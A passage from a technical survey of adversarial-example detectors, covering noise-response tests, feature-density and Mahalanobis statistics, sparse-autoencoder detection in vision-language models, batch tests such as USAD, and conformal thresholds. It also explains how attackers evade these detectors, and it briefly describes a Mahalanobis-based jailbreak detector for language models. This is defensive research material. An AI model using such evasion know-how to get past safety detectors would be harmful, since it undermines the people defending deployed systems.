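In one example, the network correctly labels a picture "soccer" but labels an adversarial version "golf". The adversarial label changes at $\sigma = 0.1$, while the clean label lasts until about 2.4, a gap of about 2.3. This is a single pair, and other pairs may have much narrower gaps. The adversarial image's new label is "spotlight", so the noise exposes the attack without restoring the correct class. The values of $\sigma$ are not standard deviations of pixel noise, because in Falcon $\sigma$ multiplies a pattern computed from the image.

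Even if the gap is positive for every pair, one noise strength may not work for all of them. Suppose one adversarial image has a tolerance of 0.1 and its clean original 0.4, while a second pair has tolerances of 0.5 and 2.4. No single $\sigma$ lies in both ranges. A detector could set the strength separately for each image, but it receives only one image from each pair, so it cannot measure the gap.

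### How much noise is enough to cross the boundary?

Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, derived a rule for choosing the noise strength from the size of the attack. Their detector measures how much confidence the classifier loses in its original prediction. If $F_c(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class $c$ and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, the relative change is

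$$r = \frac{F_c(x) - F_c(x+\eta)}{F_c(x)} .$$

A fall in confidence from 90% to 45% gives $r = 0.5$. The detector repeats the measurement with $m$ noise draws and records 17 quantiles of the results, from 10% to 90% in steps of five percentage points. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then uses these quantiles to separate clean inputs from adversarial ones. It has to be trained on both, so the defender needs adversarial examples from at least one attack. The choice of training attack had a mild effect in one test on CIFAR-10. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught 98.7% of CW examples after training on CW, and 95% after training on BIM.

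The rule for the noise strength comes from a simplified picture of the decision boundary. Huang and colleagues assume that the boundary is flat, passes through the clean input and lies at right angles to the perturbation $\delta$. The adversarial input is then at a distance $\|\delta\|_2$ from the boundary. Only the component of the noise along $\delta$ matters, and this component follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. One draw therefore crosses the boundary with probability

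$$p = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. At least one of $m$ draws crosses with probability $1 - (1-p)^m$. If $p$ is at least $1/m$, this probability exceeds $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. Solving for the size of the perturbation gives

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \kappa\sigma, \qquad \kappa = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

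With 50 draws, $\kappa$ is 2.05, so for any perturbation up to about twice the noise scale, there is at least a 63% chance that one or more of the 50 noisy copies will cross back. For a flat boundary, crossing back is least likely when the boundary is at right angles to the perturbation, because tilting it brings it closer to the adversarial input.

The rule can require a lot of noise. Huang and colleagues list a perturbation size of 0.29 for CW on CIFAR-10, which requires a $\sigma$ of about 0.14. A max-norm attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74 and would require a $\sigma$ of 0.85, enough noise to obscure the image. Using 1,000 draws raises $\kappa$ only to 3.09, which still requires a $\sigma$ of 0.56. Detectors can work with less noise because the boundary is often closer to the adversarial input than the clean input is, and because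 confidence can fall before the label changes.

The assumption of flatness is also strong, because the boundary would have to be nearly flat over the whole length of the noise. In a CIFAR-10 image, noise of scale $\sigma$ has a total length of about $55\sigma$, which is 27 times the largest perturbation that the rule covers with 50 draws. If the region of the true class is narrow, noise can overshoot it or pass to one side of it.

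Even when the rule holds, it guarantees a crossing but not a detection. At the limit, one crossing is expected in 50 draws, but the highest quantile the detector records is the 90% quantile, which a single extreme value barely affects. For a tenth of the draws to cross, the perturbation could be no longer than $1.28\sigma$.

The bound doesn't cover clean inputs, so it gives no limit on false positives. Huang and colleagues rely on the classifier's robustness to random noise and suggest increasing it by retraining on noisy images. Retraining made a large difference on CIFAR-10, where the detector caught only about 77% of CW examples without it at a 5% false-positive rate.

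### Shaping the noise to the image

Gaussian noise disturbs every part of an image equally, including the parts on which a correct classification depends. Shen and colleagues designed Falcon to put the noise in the other parts. A compression network reduces the image to a smaller representation, from which a reconstruction network rebuilds it. Shen and colleagues train both networks only on clean images, to minimise the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images. The remaining difference, called the residual, serves as the noise pattern $n$.

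The residual consists largely of fine detail around edges and textures, because the networks preserve the main structures. An adversarial perturbation also resembles fine detail, so the compression network removes part of it. That part ends up in the residual, and the added noise therefore falls where the attacker changed the image. Although it is called noise, the pattern is always the same for a given image once the networks have been trained.

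A second stage sets the strength. A small convolutional network takes the residual as its input and outputs $\sigma$. With $x_n = x + \sigma n$ for the noisy image, its training loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma} + 0.1\,\|x_n - x\|_2 .$$

The term $1/\sigma$ rewards strong noise, and the distance term penalises large changes to the image. Since $x_n - x = \sigma n$, the loss for a given residual is $1/\sigma + 0.1\,\sigma\|n\|_2$, and elementary calculus gives the minimum:

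$$\sigma^* = \sqrt{\frac{10}{\|n\|_2}} .$$

The ideal output therefore depends only on the length of the residual. A residual of length 10 gets a strength of 1, and one of length 40 gets a strength of 0.5. The total change to the image, $\sigma^*\|n\|_2 = \sqrt{10\,\|n\|_2}$, still grows with the residual, but more slowly. The loss doesn't use the classifier or its labels, so training does not test whether $\sigma$ falls inside the tolerance gap.

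Falcon then compares the classifier's confidence scores before and after the noise, $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$S = \text{Flag}(y_1,y_2) + 1 - \cos(y_1,y_2) .$$

The flag is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of scores are proportional, and it falls towards 0 as they diverge. The default threshold is 0.5, so a changed label always triggers an alarm. An unchanged label triggers one only if the noise spreads the confidence widely. For example, if the classifier was certain before the noise was added, at least five classes must share the confidence afterwards. Used alone, the cosine separated PGD examples from clean ones better than the flag did, with an AUC of 1.00 against 0.85, but the flag did better on CW examples, with 0.94 against 0.89.

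Shen and colleagues also replaced parts of Falcon to see how much each contributed. These are the detection rates on ImageNet at a 5% false-positive rate. DSA is an attack that targets commercial services and needs few queries.

| Noise | DSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, strength set for each image | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| Residual, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 76.6% | 75.4% |
| Residual, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 84.7% | 83.3% |
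| Residual, $\sigma = 1.5$ | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Residual, $\sigma = 2.0$ | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| High-pass filter in place of the residual | 57.4% | 56.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 51.1% | 47.8% |

With a fixed strength, detection was again best in the middle of the range. Adjusting the strength to the image improved detection by 5 to 10 percentage points over the best fixed setting, and the choice of pattern mattered even more. The result for Gaussian noise doesn't apply to every detector that uses it, because Falcon classifies only one noisy copy, while the log-odds test averages over hundreds and removes much of the randomness.

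The learned pattern also depends on the kind of image. When Shen and colleagues trained Falcon on faces and tested it on photographs of objects, it detected 7% to 16% of AutoAttack examples at a 5% false-positive rate, which is little better than guessing.

### When is the gap positive?

Shen and colleagues measured the gap on 3,000 images from each of three datasets, under four attacks. It was positive in every case with Falcon's noise, but sometimes zero or negative with Gaussian noise, which means the adversarial image tolerated at least as much noise as the clean one.

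An appendix gives a theorem about when to expect a positive gap. Let $d(x)$ be the shortest step from $x$ to the decision boundary, and let $a(x)$ be the largest component that the noise for $x$ can have in that direction. If the label changes exactly when the noise has covered the distance to the boundary, the tolerance is

$$\sigma_{\max}(x) = \frac{\|d(x)\|}{a(x)} .$$

A clean input therefore tolerates more noise than an adversarial one if it is farther from the boundary and its noise points less directly towards the boundary. The theorem assumes that the clean input is farther away with a probability above $\gamma$, and that every noise pattern for the clean input has a smaller component towards the boundary than every pattern for the adversarial input. Under these assumptions, the gap is positive with a probability above $\gamma$.

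The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on its conditions. The assumption about distance may fail for some attacks, given the conflicting measurements described earlier. The assumption about direction is the reason for using the residual, but Shen and colleagues report no measurements of the components themselves. The formula for the tolerance also requires a flat boundary. Near a curved boundary, or one shared by several classes, noise at right angles to $d(x)$ can change the label too.

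The theorem's condition on direction excludes Gaussian noise. The noise has the same distribution for both inputs, so its largest component for the clean input cannot be smaller than its smallest component for the adversarial one. There may still be a statistical difference that a detector could measure over many draws.

Falcon's two tolerances also multiply different patterns. If the adversarial residual is twice as long as the clean one and points in the same direction, its tolerance is half as large even when both images are equally far from the boundary. A positive gap can therefore reflect a difference in the residuals rather than greater sensitivity to the same noise, so it is not a pure measure of robustness, though it may still help detection.

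Shen and colleagues also found that the gap is not always positive for adversarial patches, which replace a visible part of the image instead of changing all of it slightly. With patches covering 6% to 10% of the image, some adversarial images tolerated more of Falcon's noise than their clean originals. The researchers attribute this to the larger changes, which push the image farther past the boundary.

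### Adversarial inputs that respond too little

All these methods rely on noise affecting adversarial inputs more than clean ones. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, found the reverse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They added Gaussian noise $\eta$ to an image $x$ and measured the total change in the logits $Z(x)$, given by $\|Z(x+\eta) - Z(x)\|_1$. On MNIST, the logits did change more for adversarial images than for clean ones. On CIFAR-10, they changed least for the attacks with the largest budgets.

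Bhusal and colleagues suggest that clean photographs lie near decision boundaries, while strong attacks move images far beyond them into regions where the prediction is stable. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional projection of the features, which is weak evidence because such projections can distort distances. The measured responses are more direct evidence that the direction can reverse.

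A detector that flags only large responses will miss these inputs at any threshold. Bhusal and colleagues showed this with Yu and colleagues' noise test, which flags an image if noise changes the class probabilities too much. On ImageNet with a ResNet, the test had an AUC of 0.02 for PGD examples with a budget of 64/255, meaning that a clean image scored higher than an adversarial one 98% of the time. At a 10% false-positive rate, the test detected none of the attacks.

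An AUC of 0.02 means that the score separates the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the test would raise the AUC to 0.98, but would make detection worse for other attacks. For BIM examples with a budget of 8/255 on the same network, the AUC would fall from 0.81 to 0.19. PASA itself had an AUC of only 0.37 for those examples. A two-sided test, which flags both unusually large and unusually small responses, could cover both cases, but its two thresholds would have to share the permitted false positives.

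In addition to the logit measurement, PASA measures how much noise changes each pixel's share of the class score, as assigned by Integrated Gradients, a method for explaining predictions. It sets the thresholds for both measurements on clean images, but chooses the noise scale by trying several values and keeping the one that detects adversarial images best. The chosen scale, as a fraction of the pixel-value range, was 0.005 for MNIST, 0.15 for CIFAR-10 and 0.35 for ImageNet, so a setting that suits one dataset may be far from the best for another.

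The strength of the noise can itself reverse the direction. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They measured how far noise moved an image's features:

$$\text{drift}(x) = \|\phi(x+\eta) - \phi(x)\|_2 .$$

Under weak noise, adversarial images drifted slightly less than clean ones, but under strong noise they drifted much more. The same reversal appeared with uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and changes to the colours and geometry of the image, and with attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. A detector could therefore flag unusually small drift under weak noise or unusually large drift under strong noise. Near the noise level where the reversal occurs, average drift would not distinguish adversarial images from clean ones.

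Malik and colleagues propose that an attack places the features in a small region where they stay under weak noise but which they leave under strong noise. The difference largely disappeared in versions of CLIP that had been trained on adversarial examples. This fits the explanation, and also means a noise detector may lose its signal when the defender makes the network more robust.

The crossing doesn't fully explain PASA's results. Its noise on CIFAR-10 was at least as strong as the strong noise Malik and colleagues used, yet adversarial images still responded less. The attack budgets in PASA's tests went up to 64/255, so the strength of the noise relative to the attack may be what matters. The quantities also differ, because the total change in the logits after one noise draw includes the random part of the response, which the log-odds test averages away. An image deep inside the wrong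 class could have a small total response and still shift consistently towards the true class.

### Adding a test for excessive stability

Yu and colleagues chose a noise scale that hardly affected predictions on clean images (0.1 for ImageNet and 0.01 for CIFAR-10). They anticipated that an attacker could make adversarial images stable under noise, so they paired the noise test with the count of gradient steps described earlier. The detector counts the steps twice, once towards a chosen class and once towards any other class, and flags the image if the response to noise or either count is too high.

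The two kinds of test put conflicting demands on the attacker. To pass the noise test, the attacker can generate random noise during the attack and minimise the average change it causes. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska think an attack that resists noise is difficult to create, but in the ImageNet experiment by Yu and colleagues, the responses of adversarial and clean images to noise overlapped after about 100 attack steps. By then, the attack had pushed the adversarial images deeper into the wrong class, and the number of steps needed to move them out had begun to rise. After 400 attack steps, the middle ranges of these step counts for clean and adversarial images hardly overlapped.

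Tests on ImageNet used an attacker who tried to pass all the criteria at once, with a large budget of 0.1 in the maximum norm. At a 20% false-positive rate, when the attacker used a small step size, the noise test caught 58.5% of PGD examples and the count towards a chosen class caught 20.5%. With a step size ten times as large, the noise test caught 6.6% and the count caught 72.4%. The combined detector caught 49.4% with the small step size and 61.2% with the large one. It caught fewer than the better single test both times because its criteria share the permitted false positives, but the attacker could not defeat it by switching step sizes.

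Counting steps makes the detector slow. The noise test took less than a tenth of a second for a clean ImageNet image, while all the criteria together took about five seconds. Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector on data such as CIFAR-10, where clean images are less robust to noise than on ImageNet and lie farther from decision boundaries.

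## How can an input's features be compared with those of clean data?

A detector can also check, without altering the input, whether its features resemble those of clean inputs with the same predicted label. An attack moves the features far enough to change the label, but may leave them in a region where clean inputs of the new class are rare. The simplest checks need only one pass through the network and a stored summary of clean data. The difficulty is defining "rare" in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

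### Density, dimension and distance

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that the images of each class lie near a surface of low dimension and that attacks push images off it. To estimate how close an input $x$ is to the surface of its predicted class $t$, they added up its similarities to the clean training images $X_t$ of that class:

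$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|_2^2}{b^2}\right).$$

A kernel density estimate can compare the features of an input $x$ in the last hidden layer with those of the training images. Each training image adds 1 to a sum if its features coincide with those of $x$, and almost nothing if they are much farther away than the bandwidth $b$. A low total suggests an attack. If $b$ is too small, even clean inputs fall into gaps between the training images, and if it is too large, the estimate smooths over real gaps.

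Feinman and colleagues measured feature density at each step of the BIM attack on several MNIST digits. The density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the predicted label changed. An attack can therefore evade detection by moving the features close to those of clean images of the wrong class, where the density is not low.

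They therefore added a second measurement, the variation in the network's outputs over 50 runs with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. The two measurements can disagree sharply. For BIM examples pushed well past the boundary on CIFAR-10, the density was lower than for the original image in 98.8% of cases, but the dropout variance was higher in only 4.0%. The outputs for these images varied too little for the second test to work, as with the strongly attacked images that respond too little to noise. A classifier trained on both measurements had an overall AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The harmless images in this test included some with random noise as large as the attacks' perturbations, so the detector could not succeed just by detecting that an image had changed.

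Density can also miss differences in how the neighbouring points are arranged. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, illustrated this with a clean and an adversarial point that have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their 50 nearest neighbours. Their alternative measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In evenly spread data of dimension $m$, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by $2^m$. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of $x$ is

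$$\text{LID}(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

which equals $m$ when $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$. The detector estimates it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest clean neighbours:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

For instance, four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an estimated dimension of 1.7. Four at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 5.8, because nearly all are close to the outer edge, as they would be in a high-dimensional space.

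Ma and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to have higher LIDs than clean ones. An attack can alter every pixel, so it can move an input off the low-dimensional surface of clean data in any of thousands of directions. The resulting point's neighbours are then likely to come from several surfaces. In the illustration, the estimate was 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the clean one. Their detector computed the LID in every layer, using only 100 clean images for comparison, and trained a logistic classifier on the results. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 98.9% for CW examples and 82.4% for a one-step gradient attack, compared with 91.4% and 64.9% for kernel density. However, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found LID ineffective for adversarial examples made on a different network.

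### A case in which ordinary distance misleads

Kernel density and LID, as used here, both rely on Euclidean distance, which treats all directions in feature space alike. Real features vary more in some directions than in others, and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation relative to how much clean data vary in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, and scored an input by its squared distance to the nearest class:

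$$D^2(x) = \min_c\; (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

Take one class with two features, normally distributed with

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two features nearly always move together. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ but only 0.1 along $(1, -1)$. Compare the points $A = (2, 2)$ and $B = (1, -1)$:

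| Point | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Share of clean points with a larger Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 2.83 | 8/1.9 = 4.2 | 12% |
| $B$ | 1.41 | 2/0.1 = 20 | 0.005% |

$B$ is the more typical point by Euclidean distance, although its combination of feature values almost never occurs in clean data. A Euclidean threshold low enough to flag $B$ would also flag about 32% of clean points, while a Mahalanobis threshold can flag $B$ with a false-positive rate below one in 20,000.

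Lee and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for the shared covariance matrix. If the features of every class are normally distributed with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form that the network computes. The converse doesn't hold, since other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. In their experiments, assigning each image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's last layer. This suggests that the means and covariance describe the bulk of each class well, but a detector's threshold depends on the tails.

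The full detector first moves the input a small step in the direction that reduces $D^2$, which can separate abnormal inputs more clearly. It then computes the score in several layers and combines the results with a logistic classifier. The detector estimates the means and covariances from clean data alone, but learns the layer weights from a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Lee and colleagues tested how much the choice of training attack mattered, using CIFAR-10 and a 34-layer ResNet. The figures are AUCs.

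| Statistic | BIM, trained on BIM | BIM, trained on FGSM | CW, trained on CW | CW, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and confidence | 82.3% | 16.2% | 55.9% | 56.3% |
| LID | 96.3% | 95.4% | 82.2% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6% | 98.9% | 95.8% | 93.9% |

When trained on FGSM examples, the density detector usually scored BIM examples as less suspicious than clean images. The LID result for CW was also far below the 98.9% that Ma and colleagues reported on the same dataset with a smaller network, so these figures depend strongly on the set-up.

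### Later uses of the same idea

These statistics date from 2017 and 2018, and many later detectors for single inputs instead measure a response to some disturbance. Besides the noise tests, Zhou and colleagues cite LiBRe (2021), EPS-AD (2023) and PFD (2025). LiBRe takes a Bayesian approach to the network's uncertainty. EPS-AD uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to examine the input under many perturbations, and PFD also uses perturbations.

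Mahalanobis distance is still used, including for text. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies it to jailbreaks, prompts written to make a language model comply with requests it should refuse. The detector flags prompts whose features, taken from several layers of the model, lie far from those of legitimate prompts. Features from different layers have unequal variances and strong correlations. This makes the correction by $\Sigma^{-1}$ useful but also sensitive to estimation errors, which it magnifies in the directions of smallest variance. The detector therefore uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix. The legitimate prompts include openly harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so the detector flags prompts for being unusual rather than harmful.

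### Counting attack-relevant features

A newer approach first converts the features into a larger set of more specific ones. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector that does this for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. In a sparse autoencoder, the hidden layer is large but only a few of its units may be active at a time, which makes each unit more likely to represent one recurring pattern. The autoencoders in SAEgis have 32,768 such units, called features, and at most 64 may be active at once. They work on image tokens, the vectors that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B computes for the patches of an image. The developers trained the autoencoders on 500,000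 samples, only to reconstruct their inputs accurately, and left the vision-language model unchanged.

The next step is to find out which features respond to attacks. Let $a_{i,t}(x)$ be the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$, and let $T$ be the set of image tokens. Each feature receives a score that combines its strongest activation with the number $n_i(x)$ of tokens at which it is active:

$$\text{score}_i(x) = \max_{t \in T} a_{i,t}(x) \cdot \log\bigl(1 + n_i(x)\bigr).$$

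The developers averaged this score over 100 adversarial images and over 800 clean ones, and kept the 256 features with the largest difference between the two averages. To test a new image, SAEgis counts how many of these features are active at each token and takes the average:

$$N(x) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{i=1}^{256} \mathbf{1}\bigl[a_{i,t}(x) > 0\bigr].$$

The detector flags an image if its count $N(x)$ exceeds a threshold that only 2% of held-out clean images exceed. The stronger version averages the counts from three autoencoders, two in early vision layers and one at the point where image information enters the language model. The autoencoder's reconstruction error, a simpler signal, hardly differed between clean and adversarial images.

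The tests used three existing attacks and three image collections, one of them medical, with 100 clean and 100 adversarial images per test. The three-layer version caught 97.0% of attacks on average when the features, threshold and test images came from the same collection, and 96.2% when the test images came from a different one. A baseline that compares the model's ordinary hidden states with the average clean and average adversarial state caught 99.9% of attacks on a different collection, but flagged far more clean images. In the worst transfers, from medical to everyday images, the baseline's precision implies that it flagged about 95 of the 100 clean images.

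SAEgis also exceeded its target false-positive rate in some transfers. Its threshold was set to flag 2% of clean images, but the reported precision and detection rates imply that it flagged from about 1% to 22%. Clean images from a new collection can activate more of the chosen features than the images used to set the threshold.

When features were chosen on an older attack, the autoencoder at the input to the language model caught only 35% of the examples from a newer attack on everyday images. The autoencoder in the first vision layer caught 91%, and all three autoencoders together caught 99%. The two attacks apparently have more in common in fine textures than in the more abstract features of later layers. SAEgis needs some adversarial examples to choose its features, but ten were enough for an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of about 80% in one transfer test.

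### Why comparing averages is not enough

A defender with a whole batch of inputs can compare distributions. The usual statistic, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), starts from a kernel $k(x, y)$ that measures the similarity of two inputs. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent clean inputs and $y$ and $y'$ are independent inputs from the source under test, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

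A kernel maps each input to a point in a very high-dimensional space, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the two groups' average points. MMD is large when inputs resemble their own group more than the other group.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle it detects any difference. But a change in spread may increase MMD so little that a small batch cannot reveal it. Suppose a single clean feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the kernel is $\exp(-(x-y)^2/25)$. Moving the mean to 0.5 gives an $\text{MMD}^2$ of 0.016. Raising the variance to 1.5 instead gives 0.0008, about a twentieth as much. A narrower kernel reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it.

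Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness in real batches. The features of adversarial batches had clearly higher variance than those of clean ones, yet the MMD values of the two groups largely overlapped. SAMMD, the MMD test on the classifier's features mentioned earlier, raised an alarm for 91% of adversarial batches of 100 queries but only 59% of those with 20.

### Spread and sensitivity

USAD, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in June 2026, replaces MMD on the features with two more specific comparisons. The first, variance discrepancy (VD), compares how widely the features are spread. For clean inputs, the spread is

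$$V_P = \mathbb{E}[k(\phi(x),\phi(x))] - \mathbb{E}[k(\phi(x),\phi(x'))].$$

With a Gaussian kernel, the first term is 1, so $V_P$ is one minus the average similarity of two different inputs. The spread $V_Q$ of the incoming inputs has the same form, and the statistic is $\text{VD} = (V_P - V_Q)^2$. In the one-feature example, raising the variance increases the spread from 0.072 to 0.102, while moving the mean leaves it unchanged. VD can therefore detect adversarial features that are more scattered or more tightly clustered than clean ones, but not a pure shift.

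The second comparison, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), uses detector noise. For each input, the defender draws $K$ Gaussian noise vectors $\eta_k$ and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features:

$$C_x = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(\phi(x+\eta_k) - \bar\phi_x\bigr)\bigl(\phi(x+\eta_k) - \bar\phi_x\bigr)^{\top},$$

where $\bar\phi_x$ is their average. The matrix records how strongly the features respond to noise and in which directions. PCD is the squared MMD between the matrices of the clean inputs and those of the incoming inputs. Zhou and colleagues used 200 draws with a standard deviation of 1/255, which is one brightness level. Unlike the log-odds test, PCD ignores the average shift under noise and uses only the scatter around it.

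USAD puts the two statistics into a vector $s = (\text{VD}, \text{PCD})^{\top}$ and combines them as

$$T = s^{\top} S^{-1} s .$$

The matrix $S$ contains the variances and covariance of the two statistics, estimated from pairs of clean batches. The combined score has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance, which avoids counting the same evidence twice when two statistics are correlated. A permutation test sets the threshold, at a false-positive rate of 5% in the experiments.

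Zhou and colleagues compared test power at different batch sizes on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Each batch contained only PGD examples with a perturbation budget of 4/255. MMD-DUAL is an MMD test that combines several kernels.

| Test | 10 queries | 20 queries | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 83.2% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| PCD alone | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
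| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The spread of the features was enough here, and PCD added nothing. PCD mattered more in other cases, such as FGSM examples on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and 50 queries, where power was 51.6% for VD, 93.1% for PCD and 96.6% for USAD. PCD also helps against informed attackers, who can suppress the difference in spread more easily, but it makes the test slower. VD took about 0.02 seconds per batch of 50 on either dataset, while USAD took 0.13 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on ImageNet.

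USAD also detected adversarial examples created on other networks. Zhou and colleagues created examples on three other classifiers and tested them with ResNet-18 features. USAD's power was 100% for all five attacks, while SAMMD's power for AutoAttack examples fell from 99.5% to below 40%.

### Weak attacks, harmless shifts and rare attacks

USAD is much less reliable at detecting attacks with small perturbation budgets. With 50 queries and a budget of 4/255, it detected at least 98.7% of batches for each of the five attacks on CIFAR-10 and at least 96.6% on ImageNet. At 1/255, it detected between 21.9% and 81.0% of batches on CIFAR-10 and between 13.5% and 74.8% on ImageNet, depending on the attack. FGSM was the easiest attack to detect on CIFAR-10 and the hardest on ImageNet.

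The results for small budgets also varied between experiments. For PGD on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, USAD's power was 92.5% in the main comparison but about 78% in a later one with 100 reference images, where VD alone did equally well. Adding MMD as a third statistic lowered the test's power at 1/255 from 76.9% to 61.1%. An uninformative statistic adds random variation, which can hide the signal from the others.

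Harmless shifts in the data can also trigger the test. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of clean test images collected to match CIFAR-10. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, VD flagged 9.75% of clean CIFAR-10.1 batches and PCD flagged 7.77%. When Zhou and colleagues raised the thresholds until only 1% of these batches were flagged, both statistics still detected more than 99% of PGD batches at 4/255. However, this adjustment requires examples of the harmless shift in advance, and CIFAR-10.1 is a mild shift. A weaker attack would also be harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10.1.

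When USAD raises an alarm, the defender can split both statistics into contributions from individual queries and inspect the queries with the largest contributions first. The guarantee on false positives applies only to the batch as a whole, so this ranking doesn't establish which queries are adversarial.

An attacker's queries may also make up only a small part of the batch. These are the alarm rates for batches of 50 that mix clean images with PGD examples at 4/255:

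| Adversarial share | SAMMD | PCD alone | VD alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82.8% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 34.4% | 35.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 19.6% | 14.2% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 6.6% | 77.8% | 35.0% |
| 0% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

At an adversarial share of 20%, PCD raised hardly more alarms than on clean batches, and including it reduced power from 77.8% to 35.0%.

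Larger batches help, but only up to a point. With a budget of 8/255 and 100 clean reference images, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 queries raised USAD's power from 65.0% to 96.1% when 10% of the queries were adversarial. At 5% it rose from 15.0% to 39.6%, and at 2% it reached only 11.1%. Zhou and colleagues explain this with an approximate condition for reliable detection. If $\eta$ now stands for the adversarial share and $\Delta$ for the difference between clean and adversarial inputs in the relevant statistic, then

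$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\eta^2\Delta^2$$

must be large enough, where $n$ is the number of reference images and $m$ the number of queries. Halving the adversarial share therefore requires a first factor about four times as large. With 100 reference images, that factor is 33 for 50 queries and 91 for 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. Beyond that point, detecting rarer attacks requires more clean reference images as well as more queries.

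## How is the false-positive rate set, and what does it cost?

The simplest way to control false positives is to run the detector on clean inputs and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of their scores exceed it. This works for any score, whether a log-odds shift, a Mahalanobis distance or a similarity to stored queries. It requires no adversarial examples and no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

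### Setting the threshold on clean inputs

Suppose a defender scores 999 clean inputs not used to build the detector and sets the threshold at the 990th smallest score. If these scores and the score of a new clean input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten highest, so the false-positive rate is 10/1,000, or 1%, and ties can only lower it. For $n$ clean scores and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.

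Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study an equivalent rule. With high scores counting as suspicious, it gives each input the value

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and flags the input when $p(x) \le \alpha$. An input that scores higher than all 999 clean ones gets a $p$ of 0.001, the lowest possible.

The 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 clean inputs that the defender might have collected, but the defender has only one set. To see how much the rate varies, replace each score by the share of clean inputs that score lower. For independent, continuous scores, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The 990th smallest of 999 uniform numbers follows a Beta(990, 10) distribution, so the false-positive rate, which is one minus that number, follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. Its mean is 1% and its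 standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1001}} \approx 0.0031,$$

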